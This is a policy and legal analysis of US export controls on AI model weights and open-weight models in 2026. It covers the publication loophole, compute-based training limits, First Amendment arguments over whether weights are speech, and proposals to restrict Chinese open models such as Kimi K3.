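The argument for tying the control to open models is that guarding a closed model is pointless when anyone can download a better one. The Export Control Reform Act similarly states that unilateral controls are less effective for items widely available from foreign sources. For example, the day after Anthropic switched off its two models under the June 2026 order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware anywhere. Z.ai must have finished the model before it heard of the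 order, but the order gave it a selling point. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, concludes from the order's reversal that such a restriction is difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. But the government had another reason to reverse the order, since Anthropic had agreed to new safeguards.

The main objection to such a test is that a foreign publisher could loosen American export controls without any decision by BIS. Moonshot's release of K3, for example, would have ended the license requirement for every weaker American model. The harm would usually be small, because the newly exempted models would be worse than the open one. It would be larger if a publisher had tuned its model to score well on the benchmarks BIS used, because the test would then exempt closed models that were stronger or had some dangerous skill the open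 model lacked. BIS could reduce this risk by comparing models on the skills it fears, such as hacking or biology, instead of on a general average.

The binding text would have worked differently, because Note 2 compared models by training operations. On the estimate above, matching K3 required far fewer than 10^26 operations, so K3's release would not have freed any model from control, even closed models that K3 outranked.

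Even a three-month lead can be worth protecting. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws a new model can find, before criminals have an equally good one. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far open models trail in ability. If AI progress doubles in speed while the lag stays at three months, the gap in ability doubles.

### Publishing as a way out

Foreign developers could avoid ECCN 4E091 entirely by publishing their weights. The Brazilian developer in the earlier example needed a license to send its closed model to a Chilean partner, but it could have posted the weights on a public website for the partner to download. A Beijing developer that had trained a model in Malaysia could have brought the weights home the same way.

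Publishing weights lets competitors run the model and undercut its maker, and a military laboratory would not want to reveal what it had built. ECCN 4E091 would therefore still have put some constraint on developers that needed secrecy, but not on companies like Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish their best models anyway to win users. For a developer undecided about publishing, a rule meant to limit the spread of weights would have been a reason to publish them, because a private transfer to Chile needed a license and a public release did not.

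*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. That overstates the case for January 2025, when the strongest models were all closed and their American developers had strong commercial reasons to keep them closed. The argument fits late 2026 better, when several developers near the frontier publish their weights by default.

BIS could have closed this loophole by requiring a license to publish weights trained on American chips. Its January 2026 terms for selling H200 chips to China came close to this, since they limit transfers of weights and make no exception for publication, but they bind only buyers who accept them.

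### What a training limit can and cannot reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Khawam reasons that a license requirement makes someone withhold an item until the government agrees, and that after publication neither the developer nor the thousands of people with copies have anything left to withhold. An effective control must therefore apply to something that is still scarce. For a model that does not yet exist, the obvious candidate is the chips that will train it.

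According to Open Models, Closed Minds, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, had used export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand, along with a platform designed to evade detection while Moonshot copied capabilities from a rival's model. Such rentals were generally lawful at the time. If a Thai operator wanted to supply a cluster above 12 million TPP for a model like K3 today, section 744.24 would require a license, even if the developer planned to publish the weights, as Moonshot did. A cluster at that threshold would take about 22 months to complete a run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations, under the same assumptions as before.

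The limit came too late for K3, which anyone can already download. Running one copy at 8 bits per weight takes about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 5% of the threshold. A Chinese company can also train K3 further. A cluster just under the threshold performs about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or 14% of the estimated total for K3's training. DeepSeek needed far less than 14% of the computing used to train V3 to turn it into the reasoning model R1. Published weights therefore let a developer do more with the computing that BIS still allows, because it can start with a model that it could not have trained under the limit.

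Section 744.24 also does not cover training on chips outside American jurisdiction. Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. An image model needs much less computing than K3, but Chinese factories are making more of these chips each year. Developers outside the countries of concern are also free to train models and publish their weights. If a French or American laboratory releases a frontier model this way, the Chinese companies that BIS has kept from training one can download it.

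An August 2026 article in Just Security concludes that export controls can delay an adversary and make the frontier harder to reach, but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and the communities that adapt them have spread innovation around the world. This argument is persuasive for existing models but weaker for the next generation. Most of the leading open models come from a handful of Chinese companies that need very large clusters, so slowing those companies would also slow the development of the best open models.

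If a training limit widens the gap between open and closed models, a weights control would have more to protect, so the two controls would support each other.

### The "published" exclusion

BIS would have to change its own regulations to control publication. It could add model weights to the exceptions in § 734.7, the exclusion for published material. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual rulemaking procedures and from ordinary judicial review, and Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

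An amended § 734.7 would bind American publishers first. BIS could try to apply the foreign direct product rule to Moonshot, a Beijing company, if the company had used American chips, but BIS could not make it take its model weights off a Chinese website.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, the exclusion also implements the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, like the exception for "informational materials" in US sanctions law. If BIS removed weights from the exclusion, an American developer could sue, arguing that the government was censoring speech.

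### Are model weights speech?

The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. As Lawfare recounts, the State Department would not let him share the program's source code or the academic paper describing it. A federal district court held that both were speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it occurs. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules before a new decision, so the case left no binding appellate precedent.

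The Lawfare article argues that the right recognized in Bernstein should not extend to weights. Programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. People download weights to run them on a computer, not to learn what a developer thinks by reading two trillion numbers, so the file looks more like a machine part than an essay.

On the other side, another Lawfare article calls language models "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression and they model expressive activity. Its author concedes that this is contestable. If a court accepted it, the government would have to meet strict scrutiny by showing that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) emphasizes the rights to receive information and to exercise editorial control. The right to receive information matters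 most for Chinese models. Americans who want to download Moonshot's models have First Amendment rights even though the company, in Beijing, does not. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the recipient asked for it.

Courts seem most likely to give model weights some First Amendment protection, but not the strongest kind. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's outputs are poorly described as communication between people, since they may express opinions that nobody at the company holds. But the article does not deny weights all First Amendment protection. A federal appeals court took a similar approach to software in 2001. It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at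 what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a restriction not much broader than necessary. *The Open Weight Paradox* is therefore wrong to suggest that any restraint on publishing code faces strict scrutiny. Under the intermediate standard, the government might be able to defend a license requirement for models with proven abilities in, say, biological weapons. It would have more trouble defending one for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because that threshold is a very rough guide to danger.

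Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that whether weights are speech is an open question and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. If the courts decide that weights are speech, a system without these protections could collapse all at once, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. The government would lose little by including them even if the courts decide the opposite.

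The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film banned, and prove there that the ban is justified. In ordinary export licensing, by contrast, the applicant waits, BIS may presume denial, and the applicant has little recourse to a judge. A license for publishing weights would need faster decisions and real access to the courts, and the government would have to produce evidence about the particular model, which might be difficult if the evidence came from intelligence agencies.

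A limit on training raises fewer of these problems. Section 744.24 applies to hardware abroad, regardless of what the customer wants to compute, and mainly restricts foreign companies that have no First Amendment rights abroad. A ban on large training runs inside the United States would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, since an American developer could compare it to rationing a newspaper's paper.

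### Proposals to restrict open models in 2026

K3's release set off a debate about Chinese open models. A few hours after Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that publishing a model did not excuse stealing American intellectual property, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. He raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it seemed certain that the administration would list some Chinese companies. By mid-October it had not listed any over their open models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

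Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading K3. The list restricts what others may send to a listed company, and an American who downloads K3 sends Moonshot nothing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it describes a listing as a way to block American access to a company's technology. A listing would affect Moonshot's supply of American goods and software, and so its next model. Many American companies might also drop K3 to avoid being associated with a listed firm.

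Officials have instead tried to discourage the use of Chinese models. A defense bill of December 2025 required the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models, citing the program that removed Huawei equipment from American telephone networks. In November 2026 the administration was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Disclosure would avoid a fight over censorship, but it might embarrass companies without making anyone safer, since an open model running on Airbnb's own servers does not have to send any data to China.

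A broader proposal would treat dangerous open and closed models alike. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them, including open ones. It argues that removable safeguards are no reason to exempt open models, since people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. The article also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is right that a ban wouldn't stop anyone who has a few dozen chips and is willing to break the law. But it could still stop American cloud companies from offering a dangerous model to millions of customers, which would limit casual misuse.

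*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, assigned before release based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. This would work for American and European developers, whose governments could require the assessment, but it would not bind Moonshot unless China adopted it too.

In July, Anthropic said it does not want to ban open weights and regards models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It does want to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on large-scale distillation. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) replies that these measures would ban everything that makes open models good. Nvidia led an open letter defending open models. Anthropic and Nvidia both have money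 at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones. Techdirt is right that Chinese developers' models would improve more slowly, which is what people who fear misuse of those models want the restrictions to achieve.

China's government has the most direct power over these releases. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes from these demands that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. By October, Beijing had proposed its own export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a warning that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. If it did, the models already published would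 remain in circulation, but closed American models would pull further ahead of them, so a control on American weights would protect a larger lead.
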